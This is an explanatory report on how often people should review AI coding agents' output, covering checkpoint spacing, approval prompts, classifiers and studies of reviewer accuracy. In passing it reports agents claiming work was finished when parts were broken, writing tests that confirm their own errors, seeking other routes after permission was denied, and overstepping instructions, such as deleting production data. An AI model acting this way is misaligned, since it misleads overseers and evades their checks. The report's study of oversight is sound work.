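# How often people should review the work of AI agents that build software and AI systems

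## What human review of an AI agent's work involves

An AI coding agent is a language model that carries out a software task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor and a command line. A person gives it a goal, such as "let customers export their invoices". The agent reads the existing code, writes new code, runs it, corrects it and hands over a result. Companies use these agents to build ordinary software and to produce training data, experiments and tests of what a model can do when they develop new AI systems. In human review, a person examines what the agent has done or is about to do and decides whether to approve it.

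As agents write more of the code, every team that uses them has to decide how often a person should review their work. Frequent reviews take up people's time and slow the agent down, but when reviews are rare, a mistake has time to spread into later work or reach users.

In this report, an artifact is one reviewable item of an agent's output, such as a code change, a test, a dataset or an experiment report. A fault is a mistake in an artifact that would matter if it weren't fixed, such as a wrong tax calculation but usually not a misspelt comment.

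### One build, from request to release

People exercise some control over an agent before it produces anything. For example, an engineer who wants an agent to build an invoice export might list files it must never delete, rule out certain libraries and write standing instructions about the project. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who use agents professionally. They counted this setup as one of four kinds of oversight, alongside planning with the agent, watching it run and reviewing the result.

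The agent then drafts a plan covering which data the export reads, what file format it produces, and where the button goes. A person who reads the plan can correct a misunderstanding before the agent writes any code. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) uses the documentation of four coding agents to divide the process from assignment to deployment into nine events, including plan approval. Whether the agent waits for approval depends on the product. Cursor and Claude Code each have a planning mode in which the agent cannot edit files until a person approves the plan. GitHub's Copilot agent displays its plan and continues without waiting.

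A person can step in as often as at each individual action the agent takes, such as opening a file, running a command or installing a package. Claude Code's default settings require the user to approve each action, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). OpenAI's agent Codex can be set to ask for approval only when it needs to leave its sandbox, a closed-off working area, or never to ask. Actions are worth reviewing separately from code. A command can delete data and a file read can expose a password, and Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that neither necessarily leaves a trace in the final code.

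When a piece of work is ready, the agent opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge changes into the shared code. In this artifact-level review, the reviewer sees a diff, which is a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code, and the results of any automated tests. The invoice export might produce half a dozen pull requests, including ones for the database query, the file writer, the button and the tests.

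Once all of those are in, the team can look at them together before the next phase begins. A phase is a stretch of work with a defined result, such as planning, building or testing, and it contains many artifacts. Release comes next, when the export goes live. Devin, another of the four agents, has a hosted deployment feature that requires the user's explicit approval for every deployment. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, explains why the check should come before deployment: if an action becomes irreversible at deployment, a later checkpoint can only document the result.

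An alarm, unlike the other points, has no fixed place in the sequence. It can come from a failing test, from a monitor (a program that watches the agent's behaviour) or from the agent itself. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) describes a simple one. After each block of tasks, a coordinating agent lists the files in the project folder and compares the list with the one it made at the start of the round. If a file has changed and no task declared the change, work should stop. Across the nine pieces of work studied, the coordinating agent recorded undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks and stopped work in only four of those 11. The same agent ran the check and decided how to respond, so the alarm worked only when that agent followed its instructions.

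Agents also stop on their own. Anthropic found that on complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than its users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Anthropic doesn't claim that Claude Code stopped at the right moments.

### Three arrangements

Teams can combine these points in many ways, but three arrangements cover most of the ground.

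- Per-artifact review: a person checks each artifact before anyone merges it or uses it.
- Phase-end review: a person checks the accumulated work when a phase finishes and before the next one begins.
- Failure-only escalation: the agent works on until a test, a monitor or the agent itself signals a problem, and only then does a person step in.

One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues follows a strict form of code review: "I read every single line. I approve every single line." The developer does this partly because colleagues rely on the code's owner to know exactly how it works when they make decisions about connecting their systems to it.

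The workflow that Abdo and Brom studied is closer to phase-end review. It has six stages, from a record of the product decision to archiving, and each starts only when the user invokes it. The user must say they approve each of four successive planning documents before the next stage can begin. After that, the coordinating agent hands out the tasks and checks them block by block.

The nearest large example of failure-only escalation is a product that a team at OpenAI built without writing any code by hand. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that the team, which began with three engineers, produced about a million lines of code and 1,500 merged pull requests in five months. People may review pull requests but don't have to, and other agents do almost all of the reviewing. From a single prompt, the agent can reproduce a reported bug, fix it, open a pull request, answer comments,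 repair a failed build and merge the change. It calls a person only when the work needs judgment. The match isn't perfect, since the engineers still choose the work and judge the outcomes. Lopopolo warns that the arrangement depends on tooling built for this one codebase, and that others shouldn't expect the same results without a similar investment.

Most teams combine three kinds of review. Of the 203 developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 63% required approval or a warning before risky actions, 57% watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed, and 50% added human review for high-risk changes.

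### How often, how closely, and whether work waits

"More oversight" of an agent can mean more frequent checks, closer checks, or checks that pause the work until a reviewer decides whether to approve it. A team can change each of these independently, and treating them as the same thing causes a good deal of confusion.

A permission prompt before every action makes review as frequent as possible, but not necessarily close. Among the 105 developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. (These figures are self-reported, so the true share could be higher or lower.) How closely people review also varies with the job, even when the number of checks stays the same. The interviews that included the line-by-line reader also included a developer who is happy to let an agent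 "run wild" on a prototype meant only for a demonstration.

A gate is a point that work cannot pass until a check has approved it. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes a human gate as a point where execution pauses for permission, clarification or some other input. Many checks are not gates. For example, Cursor's automated reviewer, Bugbot, looks at every pull request but doesn't block any of them.

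An approval gate does not guarantee that anyone has looked at the work. When GitHub's Copilot agent opens a pull request, the automated workflows attached to it do not run, by default, until a person with write access clicks a button. Farrag and Saber observe that this "compels a click, not a demonstrated judgement", since a person can click without reading anything. They also found that Cursor has a product in which an agent approves pull requests below a risk level that the user set beforehand. A company could therefore put every change through an approval gate without any employee reading the low-risk ones.

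A team that wants work to wait for review must also decide how much of it waits. Jarmak lists the options as the single action, the agent's current run, the whole repository or the whole fleet of agents. If the agent keeps working during the review, other work may come to depend on something the reviewer then rejects. If everything stops, one doubtful case holds up unrelated work. Some people instead let the agent proceed without waiting for approval and watch it as it works. In Anthropic's usage data, experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often than newcomers, and also interrupt the agent more often.

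### Four kinds of cost

The most visible burden of review is the time it takes. Reviewers spend hours reading, and they have to understand code that somebody else wrote, which 59% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey rated as very or extremely demanding. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that when they ask an agent to fix one problem, they have to review the whole change again because the agent may have altered other places too.

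Waiting time is the time a project loses while finished work is queued for review. A ten-minute check can delay the project by a day if the reviewer is asleep or in meetings, and Lopopolo reports single agent runs of more than six hours, often overnight.

When a team finds a fault late, it has to repair both the fault and whatever the agent built on top of it. Smaller flaws also add up. Lopopolo's engineers at first spent every Friday cleaning up poor patterns that the agent had copied from one part of the code to another. They later gave the job to agents that scan for such patterns on a regular schedule.

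Finally, faults that nobody finds before release can cause harm. Customers may receive wrong invoices, data may leak, or an experiment may be based on a false result from the previous one. This harm falls largely on people outside the team, and it may never appear in any record of the project's costs.

More frequent checks usually take more reviewer time and cause more waiting, but they reduce rework and harm. They may not do so if reviewers have so much to read that they skim. Whether more frequent checks are worthwhile depends on the sizes of these four effects, which differ a great deal between projects. Lopopolo argues that where agents produce far more than people can attend to, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive", but that the same policy would be irresponsible where output is low. That judgment was about an internal test product with hundreds of users. Payroll software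 would call for a different one, because a missed fault does more harm when the change is riskier.

### Detection rate and silent faults

No check finds every fault. A check's detection rate is the share of the faults present that it finds. If a team plants ten faults in a batch of code and a reviewer finds seven, the detection rate is 70% for that reviewer and that kind of fault. In ordinary work, nobody knows how many faults there are, so a reviewer who reports seven may have found all of them or seven out of thirty.

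People can estimate how many problems the checks miss by reviewing some of the work that raised no flag, as Jarmak recommends. A random selection of that work is called an audit sample. Without a review like this, a month with few or no flags could mean that the agent is doing well or that the checks are poor.

A silent fault is one that causes no test to fail, sets off no alarm and prompts no request for help. An agent working on the invoice export could make one when calculating tax. A customer buys three items at $3.33 each, with 10% tax. Company policy is to add up the prices and then round the tax, which gives $1.00. The agent rounds the tax on each item first and gets 99 cents. It then writes a test based on the same misunderstanding, so the test expects 99 cents and passes. The agent reports that the work is complete, and no automated check flags the error.

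Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that when an AI system writes both the code and the tests, the tests are no longer independent evidence. The user then has to check both the code and whether the tests express what they wanted. Silent faults are also hard to see by eye. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 51% of developers said they found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 41% said they often encountered agents that claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken.

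Under per-artifact review, a person who knows the rounding policy could notice the missing cent before anything else uses the calculation. Under end-of-phase review, the same person could still notice it, but by then the monthly statements and the tax report may already use the wrong figure. Under failure-only escalation, nobody has a reason to look unless a customer complains or the case happens to be included in an audit sample.

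### A running example

The arrangements are easier to compare using one example. Suppose an agent builds a small product as 40 artifacts in four phases of ten: planning, building, testing and preparing the release. Each artifact independently has a 3% chance of containing a fault of its own. The average build would then have 1.2 faults, and about 30% of builds would have none.

In a build of 40 artifacts where later ones build on earlier ones, an early fault can affect more of the work. A wrong data format in artifact 5 can carry over into any of the 35 that follow, while a fault in artifact 38 can affect only the last two. Per-artifact review means 40 checks of one artifact each, and phase-end review means four checks of ten artifacts each. Failure-only escalation means one check per alarm, so a build that contains faults may get no checks at all if none of them raises an alarm.

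These numbers are invented for illustration. Actual fault rates depend on the agent, the difficulty of the work and what the team counts as a fault.

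## How the spacing of checks affects cost and rework

In the running example, each artifact has a separate 3% chance of a fault. The chance that a phase of ten artifacts has no faults is therefore 0.97^10, or about 74%. For the whole build of 40 artifacts, it is 0.97^40, or about 30%.

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, measured this kind of compounding in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They gave the model chains of 16 arithmetic steps, each using the result of the one before. The model got a single step wrong 4.9% of the time. At that rate, about 45% of chains should end in a correct answer, and in the test 51 of 100 did.

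An error in software usually does less damage than one in a chain like this. A fault in the invoice export's file writer may not affect the button, and agents sometimes notice their own mistakes. A wrong data format fits the arithmetic better because it carries over into later artifacts.

Checking more often limits how much work the agent builds on top of each fault, but it doesn't reduce the number of faults the agent produces.

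### The square-root rule

Suppose a person checks the work after every k artifacts and, for now, finds every fault. Three other quantities matter:

- C is the cost of one check, say 20 minutes.
- p is the chance that an artifact contains a fault of its own, here 3%.
- w is the cost of redoing one artifact, say ten minutes.

If a check costs C however much work it covers, each artifact's share of it is C/k, which shrinks as the checks move further apart. Rework grows instead. A fault is equally likely to occur anywhere in the batch, so by the time of the check about half the batch, k/2 artifacts, depends on it. Redoing them costs wk/2. Each artifact has a chance p of starting such a loss, so the total cost per artifact is

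C/k + pwk/2

This is lowest when the two terms are equal, which happens at

k = √(2C/(pw))

With the numbers above, k is √(40/0.3), or about 11.5. The best interval is a little longer than one phase of the running example. Over the whole build of 40 artifacts, the formula gives these costs:

| Artifacts between checks | Number of checks | Checking (minutes) | Rework (minutes) | Total (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
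| 1 | 40 | 800 | 6 | 806 |
| 5 | 8 | 160 | 30 | 190 |
| 10 | 4 | 80 | 60 | 140 |
| 20 | 2 | 40 | 120 | 160 |
| 40 | 1 | 20 | 240 | 260 |

The formula is an approximation and is least accurate in the top and bottom rows. A fault caught immediately still means redoing one whole artifact, so the 6 in the top row should be 12. In the bottom row, several faults may affect the same artifact, which needs redoing only once, so the expected rework is closer to 170 minutes than 240.

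The total changes slowly near the best interval. A team that checks after every 20 artifacts instead of every ten spends only 20 more minutes over the build, so it can choose a good interval without precise estimates of p or w. But checking after every artifact takes almost six times as much time in total as checking after every ten.

Because of the square root, the best interval also grows more slowly than the fault rate falls as agents improve. If p falls tenfold, from 3% to 0.3%, the best interval grows only about 3.2 times, to roughly 37 artifacts. Faults are rarer, but with longer intervals agents build more work on each one before anyone looks.

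The weakest assumption is that every check takes 20 minutes, since reading ten artifacts takes longer than reading one. If checking time grows in exact proportion to the batch, waiting saves no checking time and lets faults spread, so the best interval is one artifact, as Zhao and colleagues point out. The only reason to wait is to spend less time on setup, such as opening the project and remembering what it is for. Suppose setup takes five minutes and each artifact adds one and a half minutes. A batch of ten still takes 20 minutes to check, but the best interval drops from 11.5 artifacts to about 5.8. A team using the rule should therefore find out how much of its review time is setup.

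### Where the rule comes from

Computer operators faced a similar problem long before coding agents existed. A program that ran for hours could crash and have to start again, so operators saved its state at intervals and restarted from the last save, called a checkpoint. Each save also took time. In 1974 Young showed in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* that the least time is lost when the interval is about √(2 × time to save × average time between failures). In his example, an IBM installation where a save took 15 seconds and failures came 14.72 hours apart on average, the best interval was about 21 minutes. Researchers and practitioners have used the formula ever since, according to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024).

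The factor of 2 appears because a failure wastes, on average, half the interval between checkpoints. *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) shows that this average holds regardless of how the failures are distributed, as long as the checkpoints are evenly spaced.

Young assumed that someone notices a crash more or less when it happens, and that crash destroys the work done since the last save. A fault in an agent's work, by contrast, can go unnoticed until the next check, and it ruins the work that comes after it. Both losses average half an interval, which is why the same formula fits.

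The formula fits only if the team can find the fault and keep the sound work before it. A team that throws away the whole batch loses k artifacts instead of k/2. The 2 then disappears from the formula, and the best interval falls to √(C/(pw)), or about 8.2. Zhao and colleagues derive an exact version of this case for AI agents, which also allows for redone work failing again. Their version gives about 7 in the running example.

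They also tested the formula on their arithmetic chains. When a check cost as much as one, four or 16 model calls, the cheapest of the intervals they tried was four, eight and 16 steps respectively, as they had predicted. The best interval doubled each time the cost of a check quadrupled. In a separate test, they checked 100 new chains every four steps, and each check cost slightly less than one call. Of these chains, 99 ended correctly, and a chain cost the equivalent of about 25 calls, compared with 16 for an unchecked chain. These results support the formula, but they don't show how well it works when the checker is a person, because the checker was a program that never made a mistake and the researchers set or calculated its cost.

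Young's formula also treats failures as independent, though Young knew they weren't. He wrote that they cluster in practice because "you think you have the cause of the failure fixed, but you don't". Zhao and colleagues likewise found that GPT-6 Astra's error rate varied sharply from one point in a chain to another. A reviewer who has just found a fault therefore has reason to check again sooner than the average failure rate would suggest.

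### When a check misses faults

So far every check has found every fault. The following extension, which is an illustration and not a published result, drops that assumption. Suppose each check finds a given fault with probability d, and that if it misses, every later check has the same independent chance of finding it. A fault then survives until the 1/d-th check on average. The first check comes half an interval after the fault and the others follow a full interval apart, so the average amount of affected work is k(1/d − 1/2) instead of k/2. The best interval becomes

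k = √(C/(pw(1/d − 1/2)))

When d is 1, this is the original rule. When d is 0.5, k falls from 11.5 to about 6.7, and the cost per artifact rises from about 3.5 minutes to 6. The 50% is only a round number, and the share of faults that human reviewers actually catch would have to be measured. Less reliable checks should be closer together because a missed fault remains until another check catches it, and closer checks shorten that time.

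Not every delay has this effect. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) considers computing errors that are detected only some time after they happen. If that delay doesn't depend on the spacing of the checkpoints, it adds roughly the same loss per error at any spacing, and Young's interval remains about right. The extension gives a different answer because its delay is counted in intervals, so it grows with the spacing. In *Which Verification for Soft Error Detection?*, Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues (2017) study a closely related case in high-performance computing, where detectors differ in how long they take to run and in the share of errors they find. They work out which detectors to use, how many of each, and how much work to put between them.

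The assumption that checks are independent is probably too generous for human review. A reviewer who doesn't know the company's rounding policy will miss the invoice fault at the second check for the same reason as at the first. Later checks also have to go back over earlier work, which takes time that a constant C leaves out. If both problems are serious, a different kind of check would help more than another of the same kind.

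With a 50% detection rate and six evenly spaced checks in the build of 40, about one fault in six would remain undetected after the last check. The formula covers only checking and rework, so it doesn't account for the effects of these missed faults.

### Placing checks when steps differ

Even spacing makes sense if all artifacts are alike, but they rarely are. An agent might almost always get an export button right but often get a tax calculation wrong. *On the Optimum Checkpoint Selection Problem* (Toueg and Babaoğlu, 1983) gives an algorithm for placing checkpoints in a sequence of tasks that each have their own duration, chance of success and time needed to save. The algorithm first finds the best plans for short stretches of the sequence, then combines them into a plan for the whole.

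Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, apply a similar method to people who supervise AI agents. They first watched eight people use commercial agents for jobs such as planning trips and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of the eight disliked having to wait until the end to check, and one said of checking every step, "I'd rather do it myself."

The participants mostly handled errors in the same way, which the researchers call the confirm, diagnose, correct, redo cycle. The user checks whether the current result is right. If it isn't, they go back to the last point they know was right and move forward one step at a time until they find the first error. They then tell the agent what went wrong, and the agent redoes that step and everything after it.

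The model turns this cycle into an expected time. Let T[i,j] be the time needed to finish the task correctly if the user knows that everything up to step i is right and will next check after step j. Let V(i) be the smallest T[i,j] over all possible choices of j, in other words the cost of going on from step i with the best plan. Then

T[i,j] = time to confirm step j + P(no error up to j) × V(j) + the sum, over each step m from i+1 to j, of P(first error at m) × [time to diagnose steps i+1 to m + time to correct m + time to redo m to j + V(m−1)]

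Confirming the work always takes the user time. If the check finds no error, the only time left to count is what it takes to continue from step j. If the first error is at step m, the user also has to spend time finding it, correcting it and redoing the work, and then continues from step m−1, the last one they know to be right. The redone steps may fail again, so they need another check. The researchers leave out correction time when they choose where to check, because someone has to correct every error no matter when it is found.

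The formula for T depends on later values of V, so the algorithm works backwards from the end of the task, where there is always a check. Zhou and colleagues give an example with five steps whose chances of success are 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%. Confirming, diagnosing and redoing a step each take one unit of time.

If the user has verified the first four steps, only the final check is left. It costs one unit, and there is a 15% chance of having to diagnose the error, redo the step and check again, so the expected cost is about 1.5 units. If the user has verified only the first three steps, checking after both step 4 and step 5 has an expected cost of about 3.0 units, while waiting until step 5 has an expected cost of about 2.4, so it is better to wait.

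Continuing back to the start gives the cost of each possible first check if the user places all later ones as well as possible: 7.7 units after step 1, 7.5 after step 2, 7.9 after step 3, 8.4 after step 4 and 8.9 after step 5. The best plan is therefore to check after step 2, once the two unreliable steps are over, and then leave the agent alone until the end. If the first check shows that step 2 went wrong, the user is sure only of step 1, and the best next check is after step 3. Checking after every step would cost about 9.0 units, slightly more than waiting until the end to check.

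The researchers also ran the model on a simulated 16-step image-editing task. When each step had a 70% chance of success or less, the best schedule had a check at nearly every step. At 99%, it had only the check at the end. When the researchers made four steps in the middle less reliable, the checks clustered around those four.

Another simulation compared the model's schedules with checks at random points. The random schedules did badly with very few or very many checks, but came close to the model's result with about the right number. For tasks made of similar steps, then, most of the benefit comes from having roughly the right number of checks, and their exact positions matter less.

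### The experiment with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then compared the model's schedule with a single check at the end. Forty-eight people from a university community supervised an agent that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played the cooking game Overcooked. Each person did every kind of task with both methods, with different content but the error in the same place. The order of tasks and methods varied between participants.

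Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with intermediate checks, 13.54% less than the 265 seconds with a single check at the end. Time fell by 17% for shopping, 16% for Overcooked and 7% for image editing. Participants spent more time confirming but less time searching for errors and waiting for the agent to redo work. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) said they preferred the intermediate checks and seven preferred the single check.

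The average combines very different results for early and late errors. Intermediate checks reduced the time taken by about 29% when the error came early in the task and by about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. This is expected, because little work has been built on a late error and the earlier checks have found nothing.

Each confirmation also took 38% less time on average with intermediate checks, because participants only had to consider the latest steps. This is direct evidence that a check takes longer when it covers more work, and it supports shorter intervals than the square-root rule gives with a constant C.

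*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why early checks are valuable. The researchers removed a piece of information from an agent's instructions and supplied it partway through the task. On a set of short tool-use tasks where the missing piece was the goal, agents succeeded in at least one of three attempts 78% of the time when they learned the goal after 10% of the work, 50% when they learned it after 30%, and 40% when they never learned it. By 70% of the way through, the information no longer helped.

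When the agents lacked information about which data to use, telling them helped less, but the benefit faded more slowly. Agents told 90% of the way through did worse than if nobody had told them. Some of these results rest on only a handful of tasks, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. Still, they suggest that a misunderstanding of the goal takes far more work to repair than an average fault. A team could sensibly check the agent's plan straight away, even if the first check can wait for 11 artifacts under the rule, which uses a single value of w.

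### How far the result carries

The 48-person study used simulated agents with fixed speeds and planted errors to isolate the effect of the checks. Each participant saw only one task without an error, and there was no matching task using the other method for comparison. The 13.54% therefore describes tasks with errors, and when an agent makes no errors, intermediate checks just add time.

The agent's accuracy matters too. Zhou and colleagues assumed that the agent got between 87.5% and 93% of steps right, so it would complete only about a third of tasks without an error. Coding agents can now do much better. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), an agent working without any extra checks solved 75.5% of its coding tasks in an average of 46 steps. If errors were independent and permanent, as in Zhou and colleagues' model, the agent would have to get about 99.4% of steps right to do that.

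With the times from their image-editing simulation, ten seconds to confirm and ten to redo, the square-root rule puts checks about 18 steps apart at that accuracy and about five apart at 91%. The estimate is rough because the real agent probably makes more mistakes than this and corrects some itself, but it suggests that two or three checks in such a task would save more time than one every few steps. The model's estimate of accuracy can also start cautiously low and rise as the agent proves reliable.

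Zhou and colleagues count only time, and they give a second of the agent's time the same weight as a second of the user's. That was reasonable in their experiment, where participants waited while the agent worked, which took up 78% of the total time. But an engineer can usually do something else while a coding agent works. If redoing an artifact takes the agent ten minutes but the team counts that as one minute of a person's time, w falls from ten to one. The best interval in the running example then grows from 11.5 artifacts to about 37. This is the reasoning behind Lopopolo's remark that corrections are cheap and waiting is expensive.

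The model also assumes that a user who looks at a wrong result will notice the error. People can see the errors in the study if they look, such as a missing item in a shopping cart or the wrong ingredient in a pot. The missing cent in the invoice export is much harder to spot. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) warns that in long tasks the volume and complexity of an agent's activity can exceed what users can follow and evaluate. When users miss many errors, more frequent checks will help only if a second look has a fair chance of finding what the first one missed.

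Redoing the work must also be enough to repair the damage. It isn't if the agent has already deleted the only copy of a file or emailed wrong invoices to customers. No value of w describes those cases properly, and evenly spaced checks help only if one happens to come before the action. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

The experiment compared intermediate checks with a single check at the end. It did not test confirmation at every step, so the evidence against checking that often comes from the simulations and from the complaints of the first eight users.

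*SWE-VERIFIER* offers some evidence from automated checking. At every step, the agent proposed three or five possible actions and a verifier scored them. The agent needed fewer steps than it did without the checks (38 with three candidates and 36 with five), but the total cost more than doubled in both cases. It solved 76.2% of tasks with three candidates and 76.0% with five, less than one percentage point more than without the checks. A person might catch mistakes that the verifier missed, but having a person check every step would cost far more.

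## What reviewers catch when they check every item

In per-artifact review, the agent submits each artifact, and the reviewer works out what it should do, inspects it, and then approves it or sends it back. This limits rework only if the reviewer notices a fault while reviewing the artifact that contains it.

Much of the work agents produce never gets a full review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers about 33,600 pull requests that agents opened in popular software repositories. Of these, 84% had no recorded review or were reviewed only by other agents. People can read a change without leaving a comment, so they may have been involved in more than the remaining 16%.

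### Where each step can fail

In Wu and colleagues' survey, 55% of developers found large or multi-file changes difficult to review. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compares 516 reviews that found a security defect in Chromium OS with 374 that missed one. Reviewers were less likely to find the defect when the change touched more directories and more likely to find it when the review took longer, although finding a defect may itself make a review longer.

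The reviewer then has to work out what the artifact should do, which for the invoice export includes applying the company's rounding policy. Commands often give the reviewer even less information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in real products show just the raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. The paper finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge. Some reports involved both problems.

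The order of the files can affect which bugs reviewers find. In the experiment in *First Come First Served* (2022), 106 people reviewed a change with two bugs, one near the start and one near the end. When a mishandled corner case came early, 61% of reviewers found it, compared with 36% when it came late. For the other bug, a missing "break" statement, the figures were 52% and 43%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

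The reviewer's last step is to decide, and approving is usually less work than objecting. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, which is known as approval fatigue. They approved familiar prompts without reading them and sometimes skipped review when deadlines were close. Denying permission may not stop an agent, because agents then look for another way to do the job.

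Knowing the risks doesn't seem to protect people from approval fatigue. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more actions. Developers who read diffs were less likely to approve destructive commands without looking closely.

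### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how people respond to permission prompts. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, whether or not the tester approved.

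Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. An automated classifier, which is a model that judges each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the person and the classifier disagreed, so the remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Person rejected it | 137 | 6 |
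| Person approved it | 800 | 110 |

Together, the two checks would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, only about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. Human review added little because the testers caught just 5% of the commands that the classifier let through, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

The testers' detection rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the command appeared. If it didn't, part of the drop could be because the later group included more people who click through prompts quickly.

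In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave an earlier figure of 93%. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Even a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of prompts if only 3% deserved rejection. Claude Code users also reject 39% of its plans, so they don't approve everything by reflex.

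There are good reasons to treat the 13.6% with caution. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the result to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The testers were not working on their own code, so a bad approval had no consequences for them. A developer with a real customer database at stake might read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual.

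Data from real sessions shows a similar pattern. Anthropic checked sessions that its safety systems had flagged, looking for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database. It found such harm in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions with the classifier. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because nobody randomly assigned users to a mode, and a model graded the harm.

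The classifier, which hands control back to the user after repeated blocks, also makes mistakes. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where Claude had overstepped its instructions, the classifier let 17% through. Anthropic wrote at the time that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

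The experiment also tested approval of commands, which are smaller than artifacts. A permission prompt interrupts a task and takes a second to answer, whereas a pull request arrives when a piece of work is finished, and the reviewer expects to spend several minutes on it. So the 13.6% figure is better evidence about approving every action than about reviewing every artifact.

### Finding faults in finished code

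Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to artifact review in *Looks Fine to Me*. They asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the supplied tests in two, and contained a silent fault in two. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functionality.

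In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges and refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Testing a charge with an equal refund would reveal the error, since the total should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not.

Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent faults for which the researchers had results. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did some checking beyond the required tests. In 40 cases they checked something relevant to the task, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that exposed the fault. They recognised the fault in 30 of those 35 cases, but in the other five they didn't see what the evidence meant.

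Confidence was a poor guide to success. Participants rated their confidence in their solution 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where the fault remained. The amount of typing and mouse movement didn't separate success from failure either, but time did. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the fault and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, though some of the extra time probably went into the repair itself. On the successful tasks, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

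Fix rates varied widely between faults. Nine of 12 participants fixed the refund error, but only one of 12 fixed code that wrongly merged back-to-back classes into one time slot. Beginners fixed 17% of silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

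These were short tasks with planted faults, so 39% is not an estimate for professionals who know their own codebase. The way people failed generalizes better. They usually checked something, but often not the thing that was wrong. A reviewer of the invoice export could run the agent's tests, try a few ordinary invoices and confidently approve the change without trying an invoice where the order of rounding matters.

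### Giving reviewers a better display

A clearer account of the agent's work might help reviewers who don't know where to look. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that tested this, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent browsed the web instead of writing code, but its users faced a similar problem. They had to decide whether its result was right, given a long record of how it got there.

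In the first study, participants used the agent's existing display, which lists each step and adds summaries. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three got the right answer.

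The second study compared three new displays. Participants correctly rejected 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A process that looks reasonable can still contain one bad step, which the flowchart made easy to overlook.

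In the third study, the researchers compared the original display with a new one that combined the checklist and the full record. Participants judged four answers with each display, two right and two wrong. When they caught an error, it took them an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the original. Accuracy rose from 73% with the original to 77% with the new display, which the researchers do not consider a meaningful improvement. Participants' average confidence in the wrong answers they accepted also rose, from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

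Judging by the published averages, participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. Accuracy was slightly higher with the new display only because participants rejected no correct answers, compared with two with the old one. With only 12 participants, the study could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

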